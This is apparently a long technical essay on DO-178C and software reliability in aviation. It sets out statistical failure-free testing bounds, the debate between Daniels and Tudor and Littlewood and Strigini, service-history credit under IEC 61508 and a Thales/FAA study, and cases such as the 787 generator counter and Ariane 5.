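The committee that wrote DO-178C deliberately left out the failure rate. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) quotes the committee's warning that developing software to a level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate for that software". Safety engineers therefore cannot use the level as they would use a hardware failure rate.

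The committee also considered methods that predict reliability from development data, such as the structure of the code or the pace at which testers find defects. It gave no guidance on them because the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". That judgment applied to the methods of the time and doesn't rule out a better one. Outside aviation, IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, recommends statistical testing and includes a table of how much failure-free operation would support each of its levels.

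Many summaries of DO-178C nevertheless print a failure rate next to each level. Rapita's table, for example, lists level A as "Catastrophic", with a rate of "≤ 1x10^-9" and 71 objectives. That rate is the FAA's limit for the failure condition as a whole, but a reader could easily think it means that level A software fails at most once in a billion hours. None of the 71 objectives involves measuring or estimating the software's failure rate.

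Using the 10^-9 limit as the software's failure rate in a fault tree would make the calculation circular. In the example with three computers, independent hardware failures contribute 2.5 × 10^-11 per flight hour. If an analyst entered 10^-9 for the shared program, the total would be about 1.03 × 10^-9, which is "on the order of" 10^-9 and would pass. But almost all of that total would come from the limit the analyst was supposed to be checking the design against.

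### Why more checking should mean fewer failures

Regulators tolerate hazardous conditions at 10^-7 per hour and catastrophic ones at 10^-9. For software, the catastrophic class differs only in requiring more evidence that the program is correct. Rushby noted that it is not obvious why this extra evidence should make failures a hundred times rarer, and that the question had received little attention.

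A code review can find faults, but it does not measure how often flights would trigger them. A program with one fault that ordinary turbulence triggers every hundred hours would fail a million times as often as a program with ten faults that each need a coincidence that occurs once in a billion hours.

The extra work at each level does not match the change in the tolerated failure rate either. Each step from D up to A lowers that rate by a factor of 100, but the step from D to C adds 36 objectives, C to B adds seven, and B to A adds only two. Each step also adds independence requirements.

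Holloway and Graydon's reconstruction partly explains the pattern. They found that all the differences between levels A and B concern confidence. A level A program has to meet the same correctness requirements as a level B program, but its developers have to give better reasons for believing that it does. This is a sensible way to allocate effort because it puts the most checking where a mistake would do the most harm, but it doesn't turn confidence into a failure rate. Rushby proposes to address this by treating the evidence as raising the probability that the program has no dangerous fault at all.

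Holloway and Graydon also point out that a correct program is safe only if the system requirements already include everything that safety needs and the assigned level is right. The requirements and the level both come from the aircraft's safety assessment, which is outside DO-178C. If the assessors wrongly gave level D to a program that could destroy the aircraft, the developers could meet all 26 objectives for that level without anyone reviewing the source code.

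### Does the process work?

In 2011, Rushby considered software's safety record good. No crashes had been ascribed to software, and he pointed out that it had also made flying safer. Warning systems that compare the aircraft's position with a terrain map had largely eliminated accidents in which disoriented pilots flew a working aircraft into the ground, which had previously caused half of all aviation deaths.

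In 2022, Daniels and Tudor wrote that about 27,000 commercial jets were in service, and that in nearly 30 years no passenger flight had ended in the loss of the aircraft because software developed under DO-178B or DO-178C failed to implement its requirements correctly. This claim excludes the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes because the software did what its requirements specified.

It also excludes older accidents. In 1993, an Airbus A320 overran the runway at Warsaw after its spoilers and thrust reversers deployed late. The requirements allowed them to deploy only when both main landing gear legs registered the aircraft's weight. In 2007, another A320 overran the runway at São Paulo. One of its reversers was out of service, and the pilot moved only one thrust lever to reverse. The requirements allowed either reverser to deploy only when both levers were at idle or reverse. Daniels and Tudor count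 these requirements as contributing factors. Both accidents happened before Rushby's paper, so even the claim that software had caused no crashes depended on not counting unsafe requirements as software errors.

With that restriction, the record is fairly good evidence that coding mistakes in certified software rarely destroy airliners. It is much weaker evidence that DO-178C is the reason. Rushby offers several other explanations:

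- Investigators examine accidents and incidents thoroughly, and the lessons feed into later designs and standards.
- Passenger aircraft resemble one another, and major changes come in generations 10 or 20 years apart, so a fixed list of objectives suits them.
- Few companies develop this software, most have long experience, and manufacturers such as Boeing and Airbus work closely with their suppliers.
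- Engineers whom the FAA has approved, but whom the companies employ, review each project at several stages and may know the system better than an outsider would.

Developers also test complete aircraft systems heavily, without claiming credit for this under DO-178B. Rushby found some software faults in incident reports so egregious that he wondered how the software had passed certification. He suspected that DO-178B might not be a strong guarantee by itself, and worried about the trend toward outsourcing development to companies without the same safety culture or close supervision. If experience and supervision account for much of the safety record, that record could get worse even if every project still met every DO-178B objective.

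Graydon and Holloway argue in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment* that developers' care might explain both the safety of their software and its compliance with a standard. Some participants in a 2014 workshop they organized thought that the best teams would keep building acceptably safe software if the standards disappeared. Nobody has measured the correlation between compliance and safety, and measuring it would be hard because serious failures are rare and assessors reportedly differ in strictness. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) accepts that a better process can produce better software, but finds the link too weak to be evidence that a particular program is dependable.

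The evidence for individual objectives is also thin. Hayhurst and Veerhusen report in *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* that many developers who answered an industry survey considered MC/DC difficult and its cost exorbitant. Jackson writes in *A Direct Path To Dependable Software* that studies have yet to substantiate its benefits. The missing-brackets example shows that MC/DC can catch mistakes that weaker coverage misses, but not how often programmers make such mistakes or whether reviews would have caught them anyway. Graydon and Holloway found differing opinions on its value and little public data.

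The reasons for most objectives are not on record either. Holloway and Graydon searched DO-178C and its companion documents for reasons each group of objectives should be sufficient, and often found none. According to them, the committee broadly agreed that nearly all the objectives were necessary, but agreed little on why, and even less on why an objective belongs to one level and not another.

Daniels and Tudor report that, at a meeting one of them attended, EASA said it would not accept development assurance as the only protection against a common error that could cause a total loss of flight controls. They object that this position rests on a draft that EASA never formally issued and a paper that has since been withdrawn. They consider the service record sufficient support for DO-178C.

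Researchers could test part of the claim directly. John McDermid, a participant in the 2014 workshop, proposed checking whether standards work better at their stricter levels, for example by seeing whether programs at those levels have fewer dangerous faults. The data would have to come from manufacturers' defect records, which they rarely release, partly because competitors or opposing lawyers might use them.

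## What failure-free testing can show

An assurance level does not come with a failure rate. The most direct way to estimate one is to run the finished program on realistic inputs and count its failures. The best possible result is no failures, and a short calculation gives the failure rate this result supports.

### The basic calculation

Suppose a program fails at a constant rate of r per hour. The probability that it runs for T hours without failing is

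e^(−rT)

A program that fails once in 1,000 hours on average has a probability of e^-3, or about 5 percent, of getting through a 3,000-hour test without failing, and a worse program is even less likely to. If testers conclude after every clean 3,000-hour test that the program fails less than once in 1,000 hours, they will wrongly pass at most 5 percent of the programs that are worse than that. This is what 95 percent confidence means here. It does not mean that 95 percent of the programs they pass are good enough, because that also depends on how many of the programs they test are bad.

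Setting e^(−rT) equal to 0.05 and solving for r gives the general rule:

r = ln(20) / T ≈ 3.0 / T

For 99 percent confidence the bound is ln(100) / T, or about 4.6 / T. The same numbers apply to a program that runs only on demand, with demands in place of hours. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) lists the failure-free hours and demands needed for a range of targets. The table below extends the hourly figures to the FAA's limits and converts them into years of testing.

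| Target rate per hour | FAA limit for | Hours at 95% | Hours at 99% | One test rig, 95% | 100 rigs, 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-3 | Minor conditions | 3 × 10^3 | 4.6 × 10^3 | 4 months | 30 hours |
| 10^-4 | | 3 × 10^4 | 4.6 × 10^4 | 3.4 years | 13 days |
| 10^-5 | Major conditions | 3 × 10^5 | 4.6 × 10^5 | 34 years | 4 months |
| 10^-7 | Hazardous conditions | 3 × 10^7 | 4.6 × 10^7 | 3,400 years | 34 years |
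| 10^-9 | Catastrophic conditions | 3 × 10^9 | 4.6 × 10^9 | 342,000 years | 3,400 years |

A fleet of 10,000 aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year each would need 100 years to reach three billion hours. The target rate affects the required hours much more than the confidence level does. Going from 95 to 99 percent confidence takes about 50 percent more hours, while every tenfold reduction in the rate takes ten times as many.

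The bound is not an estimate of the actual failure rate. A program that meets the 10^-9 limit will almost certainly pass a 3,000-hour test, but a program that fails on average once in 100,000 hours also has a 97% chance of passing. The test can hardly distinguish the two, although the second fails at least ten thousand times as often. It can expose a program that fails every few hundred hours.

### Butler and Finelli's test durations

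Butler and Finelli did a slightly different calculation in 1993. They asked how long testers should expect to wait for the first failure of a system that fails with probability 10^-9 on a ten-hour mission. This is 10^-10 per hour, so their target is ten times stricter than the FAA's limit. If failures arrive at a constant rate, the mean time to failure is

10 / −ln(1 − 10^-9) ≈ 10^10 hours

Testing would take 1,141,550 years with one copy of the system, 114,155 years with ten, 11,415 years with a hundred and 114 years with ten thousand. Butler and Finelli thought that fault-tolerant systems would usually cost too much for anyone to test more than ten copies.

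For the FAA's limit, these waits are a tenth as long, about 114,000 years for a single copy. The table's figure of 342,000 years is three times that because 95 percent confidence requires testing without failure for three times the average time to first failure. Stopping at the first failure makes the test as short as possible, but Butler and Finelli point out that it also creates a very high chance of rejecting a good system or accepting a bad one.

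Running several separately written programs side by side does not shorten the testing, because testers would need equally long tests to show that the programs rarely fail together.

### Fixing bugs along the way

Few programs pass testing without a failure. Developers usually fix each bug they find and keep testing, and failures become rarer. A reliability growth model fits a curve to this trend and extrapolates it to estimate how reliable the program is after the latest fix. If that worked at very low failure rates, it would make most of the testing unnecessary.

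Butler and Finelli tried extrapolating from an earlier experiment by Nagel and Skrivan, who had tested six programs and removed their bugs one at a time. One program, A1, failed on 98 percent of its inputs after the first fix, 11 percent after the second and less than 0.1 percent after the sixth. On a logarithmic scale the points lie near a straight line, with each fix dividing the failure probability by about four. To meet Butler and Finelli's target, a flight-control program that takes ten inputs a second has to fail on fewer than about 2.8 × 10^-15 of them. If the trend continued, A1 would meet that target after 23 fixes.

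But testers have to find the 23rd bug before anyone can fix it, and the model predicts it would affect only about one input in 10^14. At ten inputs a second, it would take 340,000 years on average to show up. For the other five programs, the average ranges from 45,000 to 680,000 years. Even these estimates favor the method, because they extrapolate a pattern seen over six bugs to 17 more.

The later bugs take so long to find because testing tends to find the ones that cause failures most often first. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood (2000) describes a command and control system whose estimated mean time to the next failure rose 3.6-fold, from 289 to 1,054 seconds, but only after almost 12 times as much testing. Littlewood also cites data on large IBM systems, in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of running.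 Such a fault would be nearly harmless in an office computer. In flight-control software, if each failure were catastrophic, its failure rate alone would be more than 20 times the FAA's limit, since 5,000 years is about 44 million hours.

A fix can also introduce a new fault, and nothing limits how bad that fault may be. Growth models mostly assume that fixes are perfect or that bad ones average out. These assumptions may be acceptable for ordinary software, but Littlewood recommends that assessors of safety-critical software treat a program as new after every fix, counting only the failure-free hours since then.

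### Running the tests faster

Both of Butler and Finelli's results assume that a test takes about as long as real operation. They also considered a system that takes only one input a day. If testers can check each input in a tenth of a second, the test for their target takes 1.3 years instead of a million. But flight-control software takes ten or more inputs a second, and they argued that real-time programs usually need most of their computer's capacity, which would leave little room to speed up the test.

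Computers have become much faster since then. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) describes tests by the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory on a control algorithm that was already in service. On ordinary hardware, one processor core could run the algorithm about a million times a second. Three billion hours of flight at ten inputs a second come to about 10^14 inputs, which one core could process in about three and a half years. A complete flight-control program would presumably run much more slowly, but many cores can share the work. For small programs, at least, computing time is no longer the obstacle to demonstrating a failure rate of 10^-9 per hour.

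Ashmore did not claim that such tests could establish 10^-9, and considered even a few million hours of testing barely plausible for real-time software. Littlewood and the Italian software engineer Lorenzo Strigini, who wrote one of the two standard papers on this problem, returned to it twenty years later in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011). They agreed that fast simulation had removed part of the difficulty. The remaining doubts are whether the simulated environment is right and whether the testers can tell a correct output from a wrong one, and running more tests reduces neither.

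### What to believe after a clean test

A confidence level describes a testing procedure, but a regulator wants to know how likely one particular program is to fail. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, address this question with Bayesian statistics, in which a probability is the strength of an observer's belief and changes with new evidence.

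Suppose that the observer starts out ignorant and gives equal weight to every possible failure rate. After T hours without a failure, the weight of each rate r is proportional to e^(−rT), the chance that a program with that rate would have passed the test. Averaging over all the rates gives the probability that the program will run for another t hours without failing:

T / (T + t)

If a program has run for T hours without failing, its chance of running for another t hours without failing is T/(T + t). A program therefore has an even chance of running for as long again as it already has. After 1,000 hours without failing, the chance of a failure on the next ten-hour flight is still about 1 percent. To have an even chance of running for another billion hours without failing, a program would first have to run for a billion hours without failing.

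Under the same starting assumption, the observer should be 95 percent sure that the rate is below 3.0 / T, the bound from the earlier calculation. Littlewood and Strigini expect the two approaches to agree within a factor of ten unless the observer starts with very strong beliefs.

Giving every failure rate equal weight before testing is unrealistic, as they admit. It treats very bad programs as being as believable as very good ones, and an engineer who has watched a level A project would be more optimistic. They therefore worked out how optimistic the engineer would have to be. In their example, the program must have an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, and it has passed a 1,000-hour test. One set of prior beliefs that meets this requirement gives the program a 46 percent chance of lasting a million hours before any testing, and the test raises that only to 50 percent.

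The obvious source for such strong beliefs is the record of the development method. Littlewood and Strigini apply the same reasoning here. If an observer starts out ignorant and a method has succeeded on all n of its earlier projects, the probability that it succeeds on the next one is

(n + 1) / (n + 2)

After 20 programs have actually achieved their target failure rates, there is still about a 5 percent chance that the next will fall short. For a target of 10^-9, nobody can know whether a program has succeeded until it has flown billions of hours. The formula is also optimistic, since it treats all the projects as alike. A good development record and a failure-free test together support a stronger claim than either does alone, but Littlewood and Strigini did not expect a dramatic improvement.

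### Where testing is enough

The best-known success involves the primary protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in England, which has about 100,000 lines of code and must shut the reactor down if something goes wrong. Its reliability is measured per demand because it intervenes only when the plant needs it.

Littlewood recounts that the original requirement was no more than one failure in 10,000 demands. The tests before licensing were intensive, but they did not represent the demands a real reactor would make, so nobody could calculate a failure rate from them. Experts who looked at all the evidence agreed that it supported only one failure in 1,000. This turned out to be enough once engineers re-examined the safety of the whole plant, which also had a much simpler hard-wired protection system as a backup. After licensing, engineers ran a large statistical test, which needed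 about 46,000 failure-free demands to give 99 percent confidence in no more than one failure in 10,000. *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2022) reports that statistical testing eventually demonstrated the 1-in-1,000 goal with high confidence.

Reactor protection suits this method unusually well. Real demands may be a year apart, so the outcome of one is unlikely to affect the next. *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process* (Ladkin, 2022) describes an idealized shutdown device that clears all its memory after each command, so that every demand starts from the same state. The tests are also short: if a simulated demand takes one minute, 46,000 of them take 32 days. Flight-control software runs continuously, so an hour of evidence takes an hour of running unless testers can speed up the program and its environment.

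For continuous control, showing a mean time to failure of 10,000 hours with the same 99 percent confidence takes 46,000 hours of failure-free testing, and showing 100,000 hours takes 460,000. A hundred rigs could do the longer test in a little over six months, but tests for much higher targets quickly become impractical. Testing can therefore credibly show failure probabilities down to roughly 10^-4 or 10^-5, per hour or per demand. In aviation, this meets the FAA's limit for major failure conditions but falls about four orders of magnitude short of the limit for catastrophic ones. Similarly, the British nuclear industry's guidelines in the early 1990s did not allow assuming that safety-critical software was better than 10^-4 per demand.

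Littlewood and Strigini object to being credited with a fixed limit of 10^-4 or 10^-5. In their 2011 review, they call it absurd to apply one limit to all systems, because the limit depends on the program, the available evidence and the budget. Testers can skip the statistics if a program is small enough to test on every possible input. Ashmore considers a program that takes three 8-bit numbers and three on-off flags, which have 2^27, or about 134 million, possible combinations. A 32-core computer could test them all within a day. For a program that only has to trigger a safe shutdown under certain conditions, it may be enough to test every input that meets those conditions, if there are only a few million. Somebody still has to consider what happens if the program triggers the shutdown when it shouldn't.

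### Realistic inputs

The bound of 3.0 / T is valid only if each input occurs as often in testing as in real use. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the two input distributions must be identical, not just similar. They give the example of software with a maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs switches on. The developer's records contain no failures from this mode because nobody considered it part of normal operation. If that combination occasionally occurs in a new application, the software will fail every time it does, even though the new inputs otherwise match the old ones.

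Test conditions need not match flight conditions exactly when the target failure rate is modest. Suppose a test leaves out a condition that takes up one flight hour in a million, and the program always fails in it. The test would never reveal this, however long it ran, and the program would still fail about once in a million hours. That barely affects a claim of 10^-4 failures per hour, but it invalidates a claim of 10^-9. As a rule of thumb, the missing conditions must together take up a smaller share of flight time than the failure rate the tester wants to claim.

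For this reason, a fast simulator does not solve the problem for flight control. It can generate three billion hours of flight, but to support a failure rate of 10^-9 per hour, it would have to include nearly every condition that occurs more than about once in a billion hours, at roughly the right frequency. Those conditions include combinations of ice, sensor faults, turbulence and pilot inputs that nobody has seen together. Without them, the measured failure rate would be accurate only for the simulated conditions.

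The program may also depend on inputs that nobody knows about. Ladkin and Littlewood report a case in which a developer had tried to avoid any dependence on GPS and assured assessors that the software did not use it. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working properly.

### A reliable judge

When there are millions of tests, another program, called a test oracle, has to check whether each output is right. In Ashmore's tests, the oracle was an executable formal specification, and running it cut the speed from about a million tests a second to 320.

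If an oracle misses half of all failures at random, the true bound on the failure rate is twice the calculated one, and the tester can compensate by running the test for twice as long. Failures that the oracle always misses are a much worse problem, because longer testing will not reveal them. An oracle built from the software's requirements will accept every output that follows those requirements, including dangerous ones. The 737 MAX's flight-control function did what its requirements specified, so testers could have run it against its specification for a billion simulated hours and found nothing wrong. Flawed requirements are the main known cause of accidents involving certified software, and this kind of test is nearly useless for finding them.

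### A constant rate

The formula treats all hours as interchangeable, so a hundred units running for 5,000 hours each count as much as one unit running for 500,000. This can be very wrong. For example, a hundred of the 787's generator control units could have run for 5,000 hours each without a failure, which is enough to claim a failure rate below 6 × 10^-6 per hour with 95 percent confidence, but the counter in every unit would have overflowed about 40 days later.

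The Federal Register notice shows that the FAA took this seriously enough to issue its order without the usual public comment period and to give airlines as little as seven days to switch off the power on aircraft that were due for it.

Testers can fix the calculation by choosing a better unit to count. Ladkin advises defining a trial with a known starting state and a clear end, and making sure that earlier trials cannot affect later ones. For the generator units, a trial could be the whole period from power-up to power-down. If an airline may leave an aircraft powered for 248 days, the trials must include some that long, and the first of those would expose the fault. If every airline switches the power off at least every 120 days, as the FAA ordered, the counter never reaches its limit, and shorter trials are a fair sample.

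Testers could also have set the counter close to its maximum and watched what happened, which would have taken minutes. But they would first have had to read the design or the code to know that the counter existed, and counting failure-free hours from the outside is no substitute for doing so.

Memory does not always cause this trouble. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a function that stores recent temperature readings to monitor whether the temperature is rising too fast. If it uses only a short sequence of readings, testers can treat the whole sequence as one input. Many flight-control functions also use only recent data. The trouble comes from quantities that build up after power-up, such as counters, rounding errors or memory that the program never releases.

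### An unchanged program

A failure-free record applies to one version of a program running on one kind of hardware. Daniels and Tudor point out that after any change, the count of failure-free hours starts again from zero unless the developer can justify why the earlier data still apply. They add that 10,000 hours with ten failures, all of them fixed, are much weaker evidence than 10,000 hours with none, even though both programs end up with no known bugs. In a recent case, the newest software for the A320's elevator and aileron computer was vulnerable to corrupted data, while the previous version was not. A long failure-free record for the old version would have been misleading about the new one.

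Long tests are even less practical because manufacturers update software in service. Some companies might be able to afford a four-month test on a hundred rigs once, but far fewer would repeat it for every release.

### Is software failure random?

Some engineers reject the whole approach. In a 2015 message to the mailing-list thread *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, Nick Tudor told Littlewood that running software is not a random process. He argued that a program that fails in certain circumstances will always fail in them, so in a given context of use it either works or it doesn't. Tudor's company develops tools for formal verification, which he and Dewi Daniels recommend as a better source of evidence.

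Littlewood answers that "systematic" describes how a fault turns into a failure, and does not make the time of the next failure predictable. Engineers also use probabilities to describe the failure of a sensor bearing, which has physical causes, because they cannot predict it. Littlewood is right on this narrow question, as the earlier example of the program that adds one to an integer shows.

Daniels and Tudor's 2022 paper makes a stronger argument. Most of the mathematics assumes a Bernoulli process, in which each trial, like a coin toss, has the same chance of success and does not affect the next. They argue that real software rarely behaves like this. In one example, a program counts its own runs with a 16-bit counter, works correctly 65,535 times and fails on the next run. In another, a program that cannot handle 29 February starts on 1 March 2016. By the end of 28 February 2020 it has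 run for 35,040 hours without a failure, which would support a failure rate below about 10^-4 per hour, but it fails the next day.

Ladkin replies that these examples do not refute the model because they break its conditions. The program with the counter does not start each run from the same state, so its runs are not Bernoulli trials and the formula does not apply. The program with the leap-year fault takes the date as an input, and tests on past dates alone do not sample future ones. In their response, Littlewood and Strigini call this a textbook mistake in sampling. They add that Daniels and Tudor ignore more general models that allow the failure probability to change.

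The reply is mathematically correct but less reassuring in practice. An assessor who knows about the counter or the leap-year fault can choose the right model, but could also just fix the fault. The 787 was certified with its counter fault because nobody had noticed it in time. Ladkin and Littlewood themselves describe developers who want to "put in the numbers" from operating records and claim a reliability level without checking whether the conditions hold.

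Daniels and Tudor also contrast running one copy of a program for a million hours with running a million copies for an hour each. Ladkin sees no important difference, as long as each trial is independent. Ladkin is right about devices that reset after every use, such as the reactor shutdown device, but the 787 supports Daniels and Tudor on software that stays powered for months. The answer depends on whether the program really returns to the same state, which assessors have to establish from its design.

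The two sides disagree less about airliners than the tone of the exchange suggests, since both accept that no test before entry into service can establish 10^-9. Their dispute is over more modest targets. Littlewood and Strigini worry that a general distrust of statistics will encourage developers to offer only the assurance that they followed good practice, even where, as at Sizewell B, a test could have measured the software's reliability.

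Daniels and Tudor reject statistical claims about software, yet rely on nearly 30 years of safe flying as evidence that DO-178C works. Littlewood and Strigini answer that this is itself a statistical argument, but without the numbers. To make it properly, someone would have to show that most of the systems achieved 10^-9 and that following the standard was the reason, and then estimate how likely the next aircraft type is to achieve it too.

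## When a record in service counts as evidence

A fleet accumulates hours much faster than a test laboratory. If 2,000 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year, a program installed on all of them runs for six million hours a year. Manufacturers would like certification credit for such records, whether the software has flown on another aircraft type or comes from outside aviation, such as an operating system for industrial controllers. The FAA (2002) observed in a handbook on the subject that manufacturers were increasingly looking for ways to reuse software from other domains.

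DO-178C in principle allows a program's service history, the record of its use in operation, to count as evidence. If a developer cannot show that an older program met some of the objectives, perhaps because nobody kept the detailed requirements or review records, the applicant may offer the program's service history instead, but has to convince the regulator that it gives equivalent assurance.

### What the record has to contain

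The program in the record has to be the same program that the applicant wants to install. Showing this requires knowing which version ran on which aircraft, for how long, and what changed between versions.

The program must also have worked in a similar environment. In *Final Report for Software Service History and Airborne Electronic Hardware Service Experience*, a study that the avionics maker Thales carried out for the FAA, Mutuel, Bayle and Aime (2016) turned this condition into a series of checks. Engineers compare the old and new installations, looking at the program's connections to other equipment, the functions switched on, the threshold and filter values, and the volume, frequency and range of the incoming data. If the two installations share only some operating modes, the applicant may claim the history only for those modes.

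Only hours in which the relevant function was running count as evidence. If a function runs only during the last three minutes of each two-hour flight, 20 million flight hours include 10 million landings but only 500,000 hours of that function.

Finally, someone must have noticed and reported the failures. Airlines, repair shops and manufacturers collect data for different purposes, and Mutuel and colleagues concluded that a service history assembled as an afterthought is unlikely to contain the data a certification claim needs. They recommended designing equipment to record the conditions of each failure and the running time since the last reset.

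Few claims have passed these checks. Mutuel and colleagues arranged the criteria as a decision diagram, and most of its paths ended in rejecting the service history. They also reported that in 2016 certification projects were considering service experience only for level D hardware, and not for any software.

### An hour count for each assurance level

To get around this, Mutuel and colleagues proposed giving a product an "equivalent" assurance level according to how long it has been in service. They divide the reused component's contribution to a failure condition, C, by the probability limit for that condition, P:

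minimum hours = C / P

| Level | Limit per hour | Proposed minimum hours | Failure rate that this many clean hours rule out at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10^-9 | 1,000,000 | Above 3 × 10^-6 |
| B | 10^-7 | 10,000 | Above 3 × 10^-4 |
| C | 10^-5 | 100 | Above 3 × 10^-2 |
| D | 10^-3 | 1 | Above 3 |

All four minimums are consistent with one in a thousand of the component's failures leading to a catastrophe. At that rate, a component that fails once in a million hours causes one catastrophe in a billion hours. But the service record is evidence only for the component's failure rate. The factor of a thousand has to come from an analysis of the surrounding system, and Mutuel and colleagues conceded that deriving it may be difficult.

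The hours are also weak evidence even for the rates they are supposed to show. A program that fails on average once in 100 hours has a 37 percent chance of completing the 100 hours for level C without a failure. The one hour for level D shows very little, since a program that fails on average once an hour has the same chance of completing it without a failure.

The probability limits were meant for random hardware failures. Mutuel and colleagues reused them by assuming, "in the absence of relevant statistics", that design faults occur as often as random ones. The 787's history does not support that assumption, since its four generator control units shared a fault that would have stopped them all at the same time.

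The proposal requires more than hours in service. For level A, the product must have performed its function in the intended environment without any fault. The applicant must also supply a detailed description of how its parts interact, and a second, somewhat simpler description that someone else developed independently. Level B allows a limited number of known minor faults. The FAA paid for the study but did not adopt the proposal as policy, and Mutuel and colleagues called for more research before anyone used it.

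### The industrial standard's table

IEC 61508, a safety standard used outside aviation, has four safety integrity levels (SILs), with SIL 4 the strictest. For functions that run continuously, each level corresponds to a range of dangerous failure rates per hour. Annex D in part 7 of the standard lists how many failure-free hours an existing program needs for each level. The annex is "informative", meaning it gives advice, not requirements.

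Its entries follow from the 3.0 / T rule for 95 percent confidence and the 4.6 / T rule for 99 percent. Recomputed, they are:

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Annex D, 95% | Annex D, 99% | Ladkin and Littlewood, 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10^-9 to 10^-8 | 3.0 × 10^9 | 4.6 × 10^9 | 3.0 × 10^8 |
| SIL 3 | 10^-8 to 10^-7 | 3.0 × 10^8 | 4.6 × 10^8 | 3.0 × 10^7 |
| SIL 2 | 10^-7 to 10^-6 | 3.0 × 10^7 | 4.6 × 10^7 | 3.0 × 10^6 |
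| SIL 1 | 10^-6 to 10^-5 | 3.0 × 10^6 | 4.6 × 10^6 | 3.0 × 10^5 |

Daniels and Tudor's copy of the table gives 4.6 × 10^5 hours for SIL 1 at 99 percent confidence. That must be a misprint, because it would mean that 99 percent confidence requires fewer hours than 95 percent.

Ladkin and Littlewood ask for a tenth as many hours as Annex D because they calculate from the upper end of each failure-rate range, while Annex D uses the lower end, which in effect adds a tenfold safety margin. Their reading fits the definition better, since a program that fails just under 10^-6 times an hour qualifies for SIL 2.

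The Thales proposal is far more lenient than either. The million hours it requires for level A would not be enough even for SIL 1 in Annex D, although SIL 4 begins at 10^-9 per hour, the same figure as the FAA's limit for catastrophic conditions.

Ladkin and Littlewood doubt that most operating histories fit the mathematics. They describe a client who wants to use an operating system in a SIL 3 application and has logs of about 100 million failure-free hours. They calculate that this is more than enough, though Annex D would require three times as much. But an operating system retains information from one moment to the next, so the only sensible trial is a complete run from start-up to shutdown, and hardly any two runs receive the same sequence of inputs. Ladkin and Littlewood conclude that future use would have to repeat the sequences in the log, and they cannot see how anyone would demonstrate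 that.

This asks for more than statistics requires. An opinion poll can be valid although no two respondents are alike, if the pollster draws them from the right population. The client would need to show that the new application generates inputs in the same way as the old ones did, which is still very hard if the logs come from factories and the new application is an aircraft.

### Twenty million clean hours

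Suppose that a component has run for 20 million hours without a failure, in known versions and conditions. At 95 percent confidence, its failure rate is below

3.0 / (2 × 10^7) = 1.5 × 10^-7 per hour

This failure rate is well within the FAA's limit for major failure conditions, slightly above the limit for hazardous ones and 150 times the limit for catastrophic ones. The same record would qualify for SIL 1 under Annex D and SIL 2 by Ladkin and Littlewood's count. Under the Thales proposal, it would have twenty times the hours needed for level A.

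Then the manufacturer releases an update. If the count of failure-free hours restarts, as Daniels and Tudor recommend, the bound after the new version's first million hours is only 3 × 10^-6. Mutuel and colleagues would let the developer argue from change records and repeated tests that the update added no new faults. That argument has to be very strong. If engineers are 99 percent sure that the update is harmless, but think that a harmful one would fail once in 10,000 hours, the update alone adds an expected

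0.01 × 10^-4 = 10^-6 failures per hour

which is almost seven times the bound from the old record. They would have to be about 99.85 percent sure just to keep the update's share down to 1.5 × 10^-7. The A320 recall of 2025 showed that the worry is realistic, since the previous version of the software was the safe one.

Under-reporting weakens the claim in the same way as a test oracle that misses failures. If airlines report a random half of failures, the bound doubles to 3 × 10^-7, and if they report a random tenth, it rises to 1.5 × 10^-6. The unreported failures may not be random, because a crew may clear a brief fault by resetting the computer, and a workshop may then find nothing wrong with the unit.

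The tabulated hours assume no failures, but a record with one failure can still support a weaker bound if the developer leaves the program unchanged. One failure in T = 20 million hours supports a bound of about 4.7 / T, or 2.4 × 10^-7 per hour. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, a textbook chapter on assessing critical software, instead treats a single failure as invalidating the claim. In practice, the developer would normally fix the fault, and the fixed program is a new version.

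### A new aircraft, and Ariane 5

Moving a program to a new aircraft type changes how often it runs in each condition. Suppose the program spends a share p_i of its time in condition i on the old type, and fails at a rate r_i in that condition. Its overall failure rate on the old type is the sum of all the p_i × r_i. If no condition is more than k times as common on the new type, the new failure rate is at most k times the old one. For the component with 20 million clean hours, a condition that becomes ten times as common could raise the bound to 1.5 × 10^-6 at worst.

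The textbook chapter rejects any such relaxation because software has many points where a tiny change in input completely changes its behavior. This is too strict if the only change is how often each condition occurs. But the calculation requires a complete list of the conditions that matter, and if the new aircraft meets one that the old aircraft never met, k is infinite and the record sets no limit.

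Ariane 5, the European space rocket, broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight on 4 June 1996. Its inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's position and motion, ran software from the earlier Ariane 4. The official inquiry found that one function converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which can hold values only up to 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed about five times as fast as Ariane 4, and the number exceeded that limit. The unit shut down. Its backup, which ran the same software, had shut down a moment earlier. The main computer then interpreted diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles hard to one side.

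The engineers had deliberately left this conversion unprotected because they correctly judged that Ariane 4's trajectory could not produce such a large value. The function also served no purpose on Ariane 5 after lift-off, and kept running only because of an old Ariane 4 requirement.

Daniels and Tudor cite the accident as evidence that even a small change in operating conditions can be catastrophic, though the change in horizontal velocity was not small. Counting launches would not have revealed the danger. A hundred failure-free Ariane 4 launches would have supported a failure probability below about 3 percent per launch, and a million would have supported a far lower bound, but neither bound would have applied to the new trajectory. Comparing the ranges of the input data on the two rockets, one of the checks in the Thales study, would have exposed the problem before the flight.

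### Guidance still in draft

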